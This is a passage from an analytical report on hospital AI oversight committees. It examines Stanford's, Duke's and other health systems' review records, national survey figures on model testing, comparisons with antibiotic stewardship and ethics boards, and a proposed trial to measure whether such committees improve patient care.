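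Duke's leaders have described their approach to refusing tools differently. Eric Poon told Wicklund that Duke doesn't ask for "a mountain of evidence up front" and that "we need to fail often and fail fast." Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the governance program, sounds stricter. She told Hujber, in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, that "we do not move forward" if a tool's benefits are unclear or if it creates more risk than benefit.

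Both accounts could be accurate if Duke lets teams start small and stops weak tools at a later checkpoint. The most useful figure would then be the number of tools stopped at each checkpoint, but neither leader gives it. The total of 52 models under management does not show how many others the committee turned away, if any.

### Stanford

By early 2024, Stanford Health Care had completed first-stage assessments of six proposed uses of AI and had moved two into planning and implementation. Callahan and colleagues name all six, so theirs is the most informative of the three records.

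| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Expected to pay for itself? | Result by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Yes | Went forward |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Went forward |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Yes | Did not go forward, with no reason given |
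| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | Did not go forward because it needed full-time nurses for few patients |
| Finding a type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | No | Did not go forward because it would affect too few patients |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in the hospital | About 2,700 | No | Did not go forward because the cost of missed cases was too high relative to the benefits |

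Two of the three proposals that could pay for themselves went forward, and none of the three that needed outside money did. Callahan and colleagues write that a project does not have to support itself to be approved. Six cases are too few to contradict them, because a committee picking two of the six at random would take both from the self-supporting group one time in five. But a hospital that publishes its decisions should check for this pattern first, since it should expect readers to look for it.

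An ethical concern doesn't necessarily stop a project at Stanford. Reviewers warned that the documentation tool could increase billing and therefore patients' out-of-pocket costs, but the project went forward. Callahan and colleagues say that leaders favored projects whose ethical problems they could monitor or fix by changing the workflow. For this tool, that would mean checking patients' bills after launch.

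The refusal of the calcium tool is harder to understand. The tool would have affected more patients than the screening program and was expected to pay for itself. The reviewers had asked who would be responsible for acting on the scores, and this may have been the obstacle, but Callahan and colleagues don't say so. The refusals were not necessarily final. For example, the proposal for cancer patients covered only breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma, and adding other cancers could have spread the cost of the nurses over more patients.

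The assessments changed how Stanford spent its money, but they don't show whether it chose correctly. To find out, someone would have to measure patient outcomes after the two launches and estimate what the other four tools would have done. Healthcare Innovation's January 2026 account of the program gives no newer count of decisions, but it reports that senior executives attend the committee meetings instead of sending delegates.

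### Records from other systems

In another published refusal with a stated reason, CommonSpirit removed its scribe vendor because the vendor couldn't meet the health system's requirements on patient data, the AHA reported in July 2026.

One of the fuller accounts from outside the United States is *An example of governance for AI in health services* (Whittaker, Dobson and colleagues, 2023). It describes a governance group at Waitematā, a public health service for about 650,000 people in Auckland, New Zealand. The group, which includes patients and Māori representatives, first asks whether AI is appropriate for the problem. It then works through questions in eight areas, including the perspectives of patients and of Māori. By 2023 it had applied these questions to an early concept, a model in development and a tool from an outside supplier, and had asked the teams to report back regularly.

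Before settling on these questions, the health service surveyed 1,377 patients and interviewed 12. Most patients were comfortable with staff pooling their records to improve care, as long as the data stayed private and secure. The interviewees were less comfortable when a company might profit. The governance group therefore asks what would happen to patients' data if an AI company were sold.

Whittaker and colleagues describe their committee more cautiously than most people describe their own. They call the process detailed and time-consuming, and expect its effectiveness to become clear only after reviews and audits of individual tools. They also accept that a country as small as New Zealand might do better with a single national process, although local staff would still have to approve access to data and check that a tool fits their services.

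These accounts all come from people who run the committees or work for the same organization. They know the details best, but they are more likely to write about a program they consider a success. A hospital is unlikely to publish a paper about a committee that reviewed a few models and then dissolved. The published record therefore probably makes committees look more active than they typically are.

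### Formal, emerging and personal governance

Interviews by outside researchers offer some protection against that bias. A January 2024 study in NEJM AI used the same 17 interviews at 13 US academic medical centers as the equity study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes the three types of governance the researchers found.

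A health system with *well-defined* governance has explicit and thorough procedures for reviewing predictive models. A doctor who wanted a sepsis model would know which form to complete, which tests the model had to pass and who would decide.

In *emerging* governance, a health system adapts procedures it already uses for its EHR or for decision support. For example, a sepsis model might go to the group that approves drug allergy warnings. That group would know how to keep an alert from interrupting doctors too often, but it might not think to test the model on the hospital's own patients.

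The third type is *interpersonal* or individual-driven. One person decides whether to use a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it. This can work well if the person is an experienced statistician with enough time to do the review. But two similar models could receive very different reviews a month apart, and the hospital may have no record of why.

Hospitals need not all work up through the three types, because what matters is whether someone has to test the model and whether the rules stay the same from one proposal to the next. UW Health began with an executive sponsor for each project and later created a central committee. Duke launched its AI governance as a separate structure, then merged it with its governance of other technology because, Wicklund reports, both groups were looking for the same things. That could look like a step back from the first type to the second,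 but Duke kept its checkpoints for AI.

The researchers also found that EHR vendors significantly influenced how the centers governed models. They concluded that even well-resourced academic centers had trouble finding and managing problems with predictive tools. Smaller hospitals, which the study didn't cover, probably have more trouble. The interviews ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, so they describe committees that had not yet dealt with many generative tools.

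### Backlog and turnaround

In November 2025, Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* reported that committees received nearly three submissions for every two decisions they made. Most health systems received four to six submissions a month, while half finalized fewer than three decisions. At a ratio of three to two, a committee that receives five submissions a month would have about 20 waiting after a year.

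Elion interviewed leaders at more than 20 prominent health systems and ran a survey, but its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. The company makes its money by helping health systems vet technology, so it benefits if hospitals believe their committees are overwhelmed. Its web page *Build an AI governance program that works* offers the full playbook through an order form. The ratio could also overstate the problem if some teams withdrew their proposals or submitted the same one twice.

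Other surveys make the general finding plausible. In a 2025 survey of finance managers, only 18% of health systems reported a mature AI program, and just half of those had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. These were mostly large organizations, three-quarters of them with annual patient revenue above $1 billion. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, found significant gaps in how hospitals validate AI tools and measure their success. Neither survey counted undecided proposals, so Elion's ratio still needs an independent check.

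How long a proposal waits depends partly on how often the committee meets. Stanford's executive committee holds a monthly meeting for assessment reports. According to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*, the main AI committee at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences meets quarterly, and more often if needed, while the groups beneath it meet as often as weekly. A proposal ready on a random day waits an average of about two weeks for a monthly meeting and six weeks for a quarterly one. A quarterly committee therefore works only if others can make routine decisions. At Arkansas, separate divisions assess their own vendors using a shared framework, which avoids the wait but could lead to different standards.

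Mass General Brigham also divides the work. Groups concerned with standards, health equity and patients' experience examine models in detail and inform a steering committee of senior leaders. A body that includes two-thirds of the system's senior managers oversees the steering committee. Each layer of review can catch problems, but a proposal also has to fit each group's schedule.

In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a timeline of Duke's review of Scout, a tool their institute built to answer clinicians' questions about a patient's record. The security review began in January 2026 and ended with approval on April 3. The compliance office and the oversight committee confirmed the tool on April 27, and Duke opened it to 8,306 physicians and other practitioners on July 9.

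The committee gave its confirmation 24 days after the security approval, so a faster committee would have saved little of the six months. The security review was the longest stage and led to real changes. For example, the reviewers found that an early version relied on the EHR to control who could see which patient's record and did not check access itself. They also wanted audit logs that someone outside the team could verify. The developers resolved the findings before the wider launch.

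Staff also used Scout throughout the review, and access kept expanding. By the end of 2025, 213 staff had run 6,641 tasks on it under a research protocol. This gave Duke evidence from real use, and the research ethics board provided some oversight. But a committee will find it harder to reject a tool that already has hundreds of enthusiastic users, so it should see the plan for a research pilot before the pilot starts.

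### What a review costs

The $200,000 estimate that Callahan and colleagues cite covers building a model into a hospital's workflow but not reviewing the model. Most of the review's cost is staff time, which hospitals seldom report.

According to Elion's staffing figures, two-thirds of the health systems involve at least 15 people in governance, but more than three-quarters have two or fewer full-time employees to run the program. Two employees together work about 320 hours a month. If every review took about 58 hours, as Stanford's model audits did, reviewing five proposals a month would take about 290 hours, leaving about 30 for monitoring every model already in use.

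In 2024, Stanford's team hoped to take three to five projects a year through to deployment. At one assessment a month, four projects that each needed the maximum of three assessments would fill the year, leaving no time to assess proposals that Stanford would refuse. A committee with too few analysts can end up favoring the projects it expects to approve because it doesn't have time to investigate the others.

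The remaining members' time costs the hospital money. If 15 people attend a 90-minute meeting every month, they spend 270 hours a year in meetings, not counting the time they spend reading documents. A committee that wants more money for reviews could start by recording how many hours each review takes and how many days pass before someone begins it.

### What generative tools have added to the load

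A committee can test how well a sepsis model does its one task, but a generative tool such as Scout will attempt almost anything a clinician types. In the 11 months to August 2026, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks, using 46,485 different prompts. Most asked for a summary or for a fact from the record, but about 15% asked it to evaluate or derive something. Scout's developers did not design it to diagnose patients or recommend treatment. But a user could ask a similar tool which patients seem likely to return to the hospital, and the hospital would then be using it as a predictive model without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

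Duke lets users save a prompt for reuse, and its reviewers require more evidence as more colleagues adopt the prompt.

| Number of users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every answer | The user |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patients | The local team |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety, plus teaching material | The local team, with central review |
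| All eligible users | Continuing automated checks of facts and consistency, with major findings reported | The health system's governance program |

By August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks and run them 15,322 times. Two tasks had completed health-system approval, and the other 750 remained with individuals or small groups. The tiers kept the workload manageable, since no committee could have fully reviewed 752 tasks in a year. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds, so it is less clear whether the tiers also controlled risk.

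The lower thresholds look weak. If each of five test patients counts as a pass or fail, a task must succeed for all five to exceed 85%. A task that fails for 20% of patients would still pass this test about a third of the time. Thirty runs offer much better protection, because a task that fails 10% of the time would complete all 30 without an error only about 4% of the time.

The tiers also apply only to tasks that users save. Clinicians reused unsaved prompts on more than one patient 21,346 times, considerably more often than they ran saved tasks. Colleagues may have shared some of those prompts by email or word of mouth. Duke could use the logs to find the most popular ones and ask their owners to submit them for testing, which would be worth an analyst's time.

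In April 2026, clinicians testing a single task, which drafted discharge summaries, caught a dangerous error. The task sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about medication could see the mistake. Duke changed the task so that it copied medication details word for word and made no dose calculations. Duke later extended the rule to every Scout user. No affected summary had entered a patient's record.

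Another fault was found in May, after the oversight committee had confirmed the tool. In rare cases a search could fail partway through, and Scout would write an answer without supporting evidence. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the answer and added tests before each release. They also replaced informal complaints with an error-reporting form inside the software. A committee should expect to hear about such faults after approval and should require an error-reporting form before launch.

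Stanford has shortened some reviews by leaving out parts. When staff wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the data science team skipped the simulation and the financial projection and examined only the ethics, so that a pilot could begin. An ethics review can't show how often drafts contain bad advice, so the pilot had to measure that. Stanford later gave staff a secure chat tool and then one connected to patient records. According to Healthcare Innovation, Stanford looks for tasks that people perform repeatedly and automates some of them. A committee can test an automated task much as it would test a predictive model, because the task's purpose no longer changes with each user.

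Some health systems now use AI to help with reviews. Duke's highest tier includes a language model that audits the answers of approved tasks, and Duke Health has worked with the technology company Avanade on governance software called SAIGE. Such tools can check thousands of answers that no clinician has time to read. But the dose errors at Duke looked right to anyone who didn't know the conventions, and an AI auditor might have missed them too. A hospital could test this by giving the auditor answers with known errors before relying on it. For software meant to speed up reviews, the committee should compare the days from submission to decision before and after adopting it, and check whether the faster reviews still find as many faults.

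## Whether the committees improve safety or care

The records from UW Health, Duke and Stanford contain counts of what the committees did, but they don't show whether patients were better off. An oversight committee can help patients only by changing which predictive models the hospital uses or how staff use them. A trial proving that a sepsis model saves lives would not be evidence that the committee that approved it helped, because the hospital might have bought the same model without a committee. Measuring a committee's effect requires comparing the care patients get with the committee to the care they would have got without it.

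### What would count as success

Process measures count what the committee does, such as reviews completed, while outcome measures count what happens to patients. Two other kinds of measure fall between them.

| Measure | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's activity | Reviews completed, proposals refused | Counts from a few health systems |
| Checks on models | Share of models tested on the hospital's own patients | National surveys that rely on hospitals' own answers |
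| Quality of the models in use | Positive predictive value, gaps between groups, days a failing model stays on | Single cases, with nothing to compare them with |
| Patients' outcomes | Time to antibiotics, deaths, needless blood tests | None in the national surveys or the main review of governance frameworks |

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A committee can complete 40 reviews using only vendors' figures. A hospital can test a model, find that it misses half the cases and use it anyway. An accurate alert doesn't change treatment if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

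Individual cases are encouraging. Clinicians at Duke caught a dangerous dosing error while testing a task for Scout, and Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. But nurses at Michigan noticed the problem first and might have got the alerts paused without a committee.

A study could test whether committees improve safety or care by comparing hospitals that have one with similar hospitals that don't, or by comparing one hospital before and after it set up a committee. The closest thing to a survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, screened 10,175 records, found 19 frameworks, and reports no test of any framework's effect on patients. All 19 recommend a multidisciplinary body, but this agreement among experts doesn't show that such a body works. The review looked only for documents that proposed a framework, so it could have missed a before-and-after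 study of one hospital's committee.

The reviewers also graded the frameworks with a tool for appraising health system guidance. For implementability, which covers costs, obstacles and whether the framework could work elsewhere, 17 of the 19 scored 3 or less out of 7. UW Health's account scored highest, with 6. Duke's 2022 framework scored 2, and the Health AI Partnership's list of decision points scored 1. These scores measure how fully a document covers each topic, so a low score doesn't mean that the committee works badly. The overall grades also need careful reading, because the reviewers divided the frameworks into thirds and a framework needed only 52% of the available marks to count as "high quality."

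*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management, Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found a similar gap. Several of the papers it reviewed dealt with institutional frameworks rather than direct effects on quality, and most of the empirical studies came from single hospitals or small networks.

*AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a press release from the market research firm Black Book, reports that health systems with an AI governance council were more than twice as likely to earn a positive return within 12 months of a pilot. This is a financial result, and a council could produce it by rejecting every tool that doesn't pay for itself, including some that would help patients. Richer health systems may also be more likely both to have a council and to earn a return on their projects.

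### What hospitals report about checking their models

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's (AHA) annual survey of hospitals' information technology. Chang and colleagues published the 2024 results in September 2025. They found that 66% of hospitals with predictive models had a dedicated committee or task force. The table shows how many had checked their models on their own data.

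| | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few models, 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| All or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| All or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Respondent didn't know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| Hospitals in a system, all or most models, 2024 | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals, all or most models, 2024 | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The top row is the least informative because a hospital with 50 models could count toward the 82% after testing two or three of them. The figures for all or most models are a better guide to whether a model used in a patient's care is likely to have been tested, and they rose quickly in one year.

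When asked about accuracy, 82% of respondents reported some checking, 15% didn't know, and about 3% answered "none." One in five didn't know whether anyone had tested their hospital's models for bias. The chief information officer usually fills in the survey, so these hospitals probably have no inventory that records the answer.

Only 51% of hospitals responded. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and outside any health system. Both research teams gave extra weight to the answers of hospitals that resembled those that didn't respond. Weighting can correct for differences in size and location, but not for the possibility that hospitals with weak oversight were less willing to answer questions about it.

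System hospitals are more likely than independent ones to check their models for accuracy, and the gap is growing. In 2023, 66% of system hospitals and 44% of independent ones had checked all or most of their models. A year later the gap had grown from 22 to 35 percentage points, because the system hospitals had improved and the independent ones had not. But only 37% of independent hospitals have models, compared with 86% of system hospitals. As a result, about a fifth of all hospitals in each group used models without reporting that they had checked most of them for accuracy. Independent hospitals need help with testing before they buy more models, while many systems need to check more of the models they already use.

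A few large chains may have answered the survey for all their hospitals. That would explain why for-profit hospitals had the same figure for accuracy as for bias in each year (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024). The match would be a strange coincidence if each hospital had answered for itself. The 2,253 responses may therefore represent fewer than 2,253 independent opinions.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 answers, with 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for checks after launch. It includes hospitals whose models don't connect to the EHR, which probably explains most of the difference. About 47% of hospitals carried out all three checks on all or most of their models, and 33% carried out none of the checks on that many. A national average of two checks in three can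 therefore combine hospitals that do every check on most of their models with hospitals that check only some of their models, or none.

### Why the Health Affairs figures look worse

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published a study of the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, led with the finding that fewer than half had tested for bias. Eight months later, Chang and colleagues' summary put the share that had tested for bias at 74%.

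Hospitals did not improve that fast. The two studies used the same survey a year apart, and MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals in the Health Affairs study had models, the same number as in Chang and colleagues' 2023 data. The Health Affairs figures almost match the 2023 shares for all or most models (63% and 44%), so Nong and colleagues very likely used that stricter standard.

Of the apparent 30-point improvement from 44% to 74%, 29 points come from a change of standard, because the higher figure includes hospitals that checked only some of their models for bias. The share that had checked at least a few models was already 73% in 2023 and rose by one point over the next year. A committee should instead quote the share that met the stricter standard in both years, which made real progress, rising 13 points from 44% to 57%.

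### Newer surveys

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the latest national results. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive models, and 57% had models connected to the EHR. The 57% is not comparable with the 71% for 2024, because Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that didn't know whether they had such models, whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as having none.

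Richwine and colleagues studied which hospitals use AI and for what, but not who checks it. Data on checking should exist, because in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) the American Hospital Association again asked hospitals how many models they had evaluated and who was accountable. Two small wording changes will complicate comparisons with 2024. The question about a committee for machine learning or predictive modeling is now about a committee for AI, so a committee that deals only with AI scribes would count, and 77% of hospitals now use generative AI. The question about checks after launch, which used to mention only evaluation or monitoring, now also mentions a model's "impact."

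A separate survey suggests formal oversight is spreading. Fierce Healthcare reports that 70% of health system finance chiefs said in 2025 that they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024. "Some kind of process" could include very limited oversight, and a finance chief may know little about how models are tested.

### Whether a committee leads to more checking

Chang and colleagues report how many hospitals have a committee and how many check their models, but not whether these are the same hospitals. Their totals still show that some hospitals check models without a committee, and that having one doesn't ensure checking. At least 16% of hospitals must have done some checking without a dedicated committee, since 82% checked at least a few models for accuracy and only 66% had a committee. At least 9% had a committee but didn't check most of their models for bias, since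 only 57% of hospitals did so.

The totals can't show much more, because they would be the same whether 35% or 86% of hospitals with a committee checked most of their models for bias.

The AHA sells the survey data, so a researcher could quickly find out whether hospitals with committees check their models more. Even if they do, the committees may not be the reason. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals with high operating margins, those in systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. Such hospitals can more easily staff a committee. Accuracy checks also varied by EHR vendor, with 80% of the market leader's customers checking all or most of their models, against 52% of other vendors' customers.

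A hypothetical example shows how large a false effect could be. Suppose that committees make no difference, and that 74% of system hospitals have one but only 25% of independent hospitals do. With the real rates of checking in each group, 74% of hospitals with a committee would check most of their models for accuracy, compared with 64% of those without, only because hospitals with a committee are more likely to belong to a system.

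Causation could also be reversed. A hospital may set up a committee because it tested a sepsis model and got an alarming result.

Following the same hospitals over several years would remove some of these problems but introduce others. A new committee asks people what they have tested, so the chief information officer's answer may change from "don't know" to "most models" even if nobody has run another test. With up to a fifth of respondents unsure, this could produce a sizable apparent improvement. A good committee could also make its hospital look worse. If a hospital knows of ten models and has tested eight, it can truthfully answer "most." If the committee then finds ten unregistered models that nobody has tested, the share tested drops to 40%.

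### Safe but useless models

A model could have satisfactory answers to all three questions in the 2024 survey without helping anyone. In October 2025 JAMA published a report from a summit on AI that it had held a year earlier, led by Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh. According to Medical Economics (2025), the report warns that AI is already part of nearly every layer of health care, but that health systems are using algorithms with little evidence that they improve outcomes or even that they do no harm.

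Committees are better equipped to look for harm than for benefit. Of the 19 frameworks in the 2026 review, 17 cover the assessment and management of risk, but only three of the eight written for single organizations set out post-launch measures that include patients' outcomes, the burden on staff and cost. This is understandable, because privacy breaches and biased scores are recognized problems that laws cover and people complain about. None of this is true of a sepsis alert that changes no treatment, and measuring its benefit requires a comparison group.

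An accurate model that does not improve care still uses staff time. At the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the proposed threshold would produce 1,770 alerts a year. At 30 minutes each, they would take 885 hours of nursing time away from other patients. A committee that asks only whether a model is safe and lawful would not count those lost hours as harm.

### What antibiotic oversight has shown

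Hospitals have much better evidence about overseeing antibiotic prescribing than about overseeing predictive models. In an antibiotic stewardship program, infection specialists and pharmacists try to reduce unnecessary or badly chosen prescriptions. Some programs are restrictive and require doctors to get approval before using certain drugs. Others are advisory, and a specialist reviews the prescription and suggests a change.

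The Cochrane review *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients* (Davey and colleagues, 2017) covered 221 studies, 58 of them randomized trials. In 29 trials, treatment followed the hospital's policy for 58% of patients with a stewardship intervention and 43% without one. In 14 trials, the interventions shortened courses of antibiotics by about two days. In 28 trials, 11% of patients died in each group, a favorable result because the aim was to use fewer antibiotics without putting patients at risk.

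In the review's 2013 edition, restrictive programs changed prescribing more than persuasive ones did after one month, but the researchers found no significant difference after one or two years. The 2017 edition found that restriction worked better when the program also helped doctors to prescribe well. It also reported weaker evidence that restriction could delay treatment and damage trust between specialists and ward teams.

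Oversight committees resemble stewardship programs in one way, because both must choose between advising and forbidding. The stewardship trials make it plausible that a hospital can change how its staff work by either method. They also give some support to letting a committee pause a model's use, since restriction acts faster than advice and a failing model may be doing harm every day.

The comparison is limited because stewardship teams and oversight committees review different things. A stewardship team sees thousands of prescriptions a year, has guidelines for judging them, and learns within days how each patient fared. An oversight committee may decide on 40 models a year, many of them without an agreed standard, and one wrong approval can affect thousands of patients. The trials are therefore strong evidence that stewardship works but only weak evidence that committees can change practice,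 and they don't show whether committees improve anyone's health.

### What research ethics boards have not shown

Research ethics boards resemble oversight committees more closely, because people from several professions review each study before it starts. US regulations have required such boards for federally funded research on people since the 1970s, so researchers have had about 50 years to study whether they protect participants.

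Researchers still don't know whether institutional review boards (IRBs) make study participants safer. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. The studies showed that boards took very different amounts of time and could reach different decisions, but did not establish whether the boards made participants safer. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that regulators examine how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

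This history suggests that good evidence on oversight committees is unlikely to emerge unless someone sets out to collect it. Once committees are compulsory, there are no hospitals without one to use for comparison, and supporters have little reason to test whether they work. Ethics boards may still be useful despite the lack of evidence. They may prevent harm mainly by discouraging researchers from proposing dangerous studies, an effect that would not appear in their records. Oversight committees could similarly discourage vendors and department heads from proposing dangerous models.

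Oversight committees for predictive models have less excuse than research ethics boards for not knowing whether they improve safety or care. Ethics boards are hard to evaluate because serious harm to research participants is rare, every study is different, and a board can't run a study it has stopped to check whether it was right. A predictive model makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, the hospital records what happened to each patient, and a statistician can rerun an old model on old data. If a committee refuses a sepsis model, the hospital can run it for a year without showing clinicians its predictions and find out whether the refusal was right.

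### The case that committees mainly add delay

Critics of committees can accept that some models are bad and still argue that review does more harm than good, because it is certain to delay useful models along with useless ones and its benefits are unproven. If an approved model fails, people hear about it, but they don't hear about the patients a sepsis alert would have saved while it was under review. Committee members therefore have a personal incentive to ask for more tests.

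The argument is partly right, and a hypothetical example shows when it holds. Suppose that a good sepsis model saves four lives a year, while a bad one causes two deaths a year by drawing nurses away from other patients and runs for three years before anyone notices. A six-month review would lead to two deaths for each good model it delays and prevent six for each bad model it stops. Review would save lives overall only if more than one proposal in four were bad. If the review took one month, that threshold would fall to about one in 19.

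Those figures assume that the committee catches every bad model. If it catches only half, more than 40% of proposals would have to be bad to justify a six-month review, and more than 10% to justify a one-month review. Nobody knows the true share of bad proposals. Published refusals range from one outcome in 11 at UW Health to four in six at Stanford, and Stanford's include models refused only because they were too expensive for the number of patients they would help.

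Batchelder and Dale (2026) write that North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, created its AI committee to make adoption safer, more transparent and more useful, "not to slow down innovation." That describes the committee's purpose but doesn't show whether it delays adoption. A hospital could answer critics by publishing the number of days from proposal to decision. Duke's timeline for Scout, in which the security review was the longest stage, is a rare example.

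The 2024 survey offers some indirect evidence about delay. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' checks on predictive models with their plans for generative AI.

| Kinds of check on all or most predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

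Hospitals that did all three checks were slower to start using a new tool than those that did one or two, as the critics would predict, but they were no more likely to go without it. The slowest were hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their models, although some of them may have checked a few. Careful checking may therefore delay a new tool by a year without preventing its use. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the groups differ in other ways. Half of for-profit hospitals planned to start within a year and only 7% had already started, so the decisions of a few chains could explain part of the pattern. The table also describes checking, which hospitals can do with or without a committee.

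Committees can best answer their critics by sorting proposals by risk, so that only models that could affect care wait for a full review, and by setting deadlines for their decisions.

### A study that could settle the question

The cheapest useful study would use existing survey data. A researcher could take hospitals that had no committee in 2024 and compare how checking of models changed in those that had created one by 2025 or 2026 and those that had not. The American Hospital Association (2026) has also begun to ask whether hospitals routinely use an early-detection algorithm for sepsis, so the researcher could link the answers to records of sepsis deaths. The survey answers would still be self-reported, and richer hospitals would still differ from poorer ones, but a finding of no link at all would be informative.

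A small experiment could compare the judgment of committees with that of department heads working alone. Researchers would write files on 12 invented models and plant a serious fault in six of them, such as label leakage or a threshold that would overwhelm nurses with alerts. Thirty committees and 30 department heads would each review the same files. The researchers would count how many faults each found, how many sound models each rejected and how long they took. If the department heads did as well as the committees, hospitals would have a reason to doubt the value of committee meetings.

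Neither study would show what happens in a working hospital. The fairest practical way to find out is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital eventually gets a committee and a lottery decides when.

A trial could enrol 24 hospitals, each with about ten predictive models and no dedicated committee. In 2024, about a third of hospitals with models had no such committee, so it should be possible to find enough participants. For the first four months, the only change would be that an outside team lists and tests every model. Four hospitals would then start a committee, and another four would join every four months until the last group starts in month 24. The study would end eight months later. Every committee would have the same charter, powers and amount of a statistician's time, because a trial of 24 different arrangements would be hard to interpret.

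The lottery prevents the richest or most eager hospitals from all going first. The staggered dates separate the committees' effect from changes that reach every hospital at once, such as a new vendor release or the loss of model cards when the federal transparency rule ends. Checking is improving anyway, so in a simple before-and-after study begun in 2023, the 13-point national rise in checks for bias would have looked like the effect of a new committee.

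The main outcome should be the share of models in use that fail a standard set in advance, such as a minimum PPV or a maximum gap between groups. The outside team would test the models in the same way before and after each committee begins, so that a committee couldn't improve its result just by keeping better records. If 30% of models fail without a committee and 15% fail with one, the study would need about 120 models in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty-four hospitals with ten models each would provide 240, but the study should include more because models in the same hospital tend to resemble each other.

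The other measures each need some protection against a misleading result.

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Days a failing model stays in use | Someone must date the start of the failure from stored data, not from the first complaint |
| Days from proposal to decision | Teams may give up before applying, so the study must count abandoned proposals too |
| Time from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics | Doctors could treat more patients needlessly, so the study must also count antibiotics given to patients without infection |
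| Incident reports that involve a model | Reports will probably rise at first because staff learn what to look for |
| Staff hours spent on review and on answering alerts | Committee members may not record the time they spend reading |

A trial of these committees should measure deaths, but as a check for harm rather than as the test of success. Suppose 15% of patients with sepsis die and a committee, through better models, reduces this to 14%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 39,000 patients. At 600 cases a year, the number at the made-up hospital, this would mean about 65 hospitals for a year, and more after allowing for differences between hospitals. A trial of 24 hospitals could easily miss a benefit of that size, so its organizers should say beforehand that finding no difference in deaths would not mean the committees had failed.

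The outside team will also find dangerous models in hospitals that are still waiting for their committee. It must tell the hospital at once and should record the model as a failure on that date. These warnings will make the waiting hospitals safer, so the experiment will understate the committees' benefit. The organizers should accept this bias and report it.
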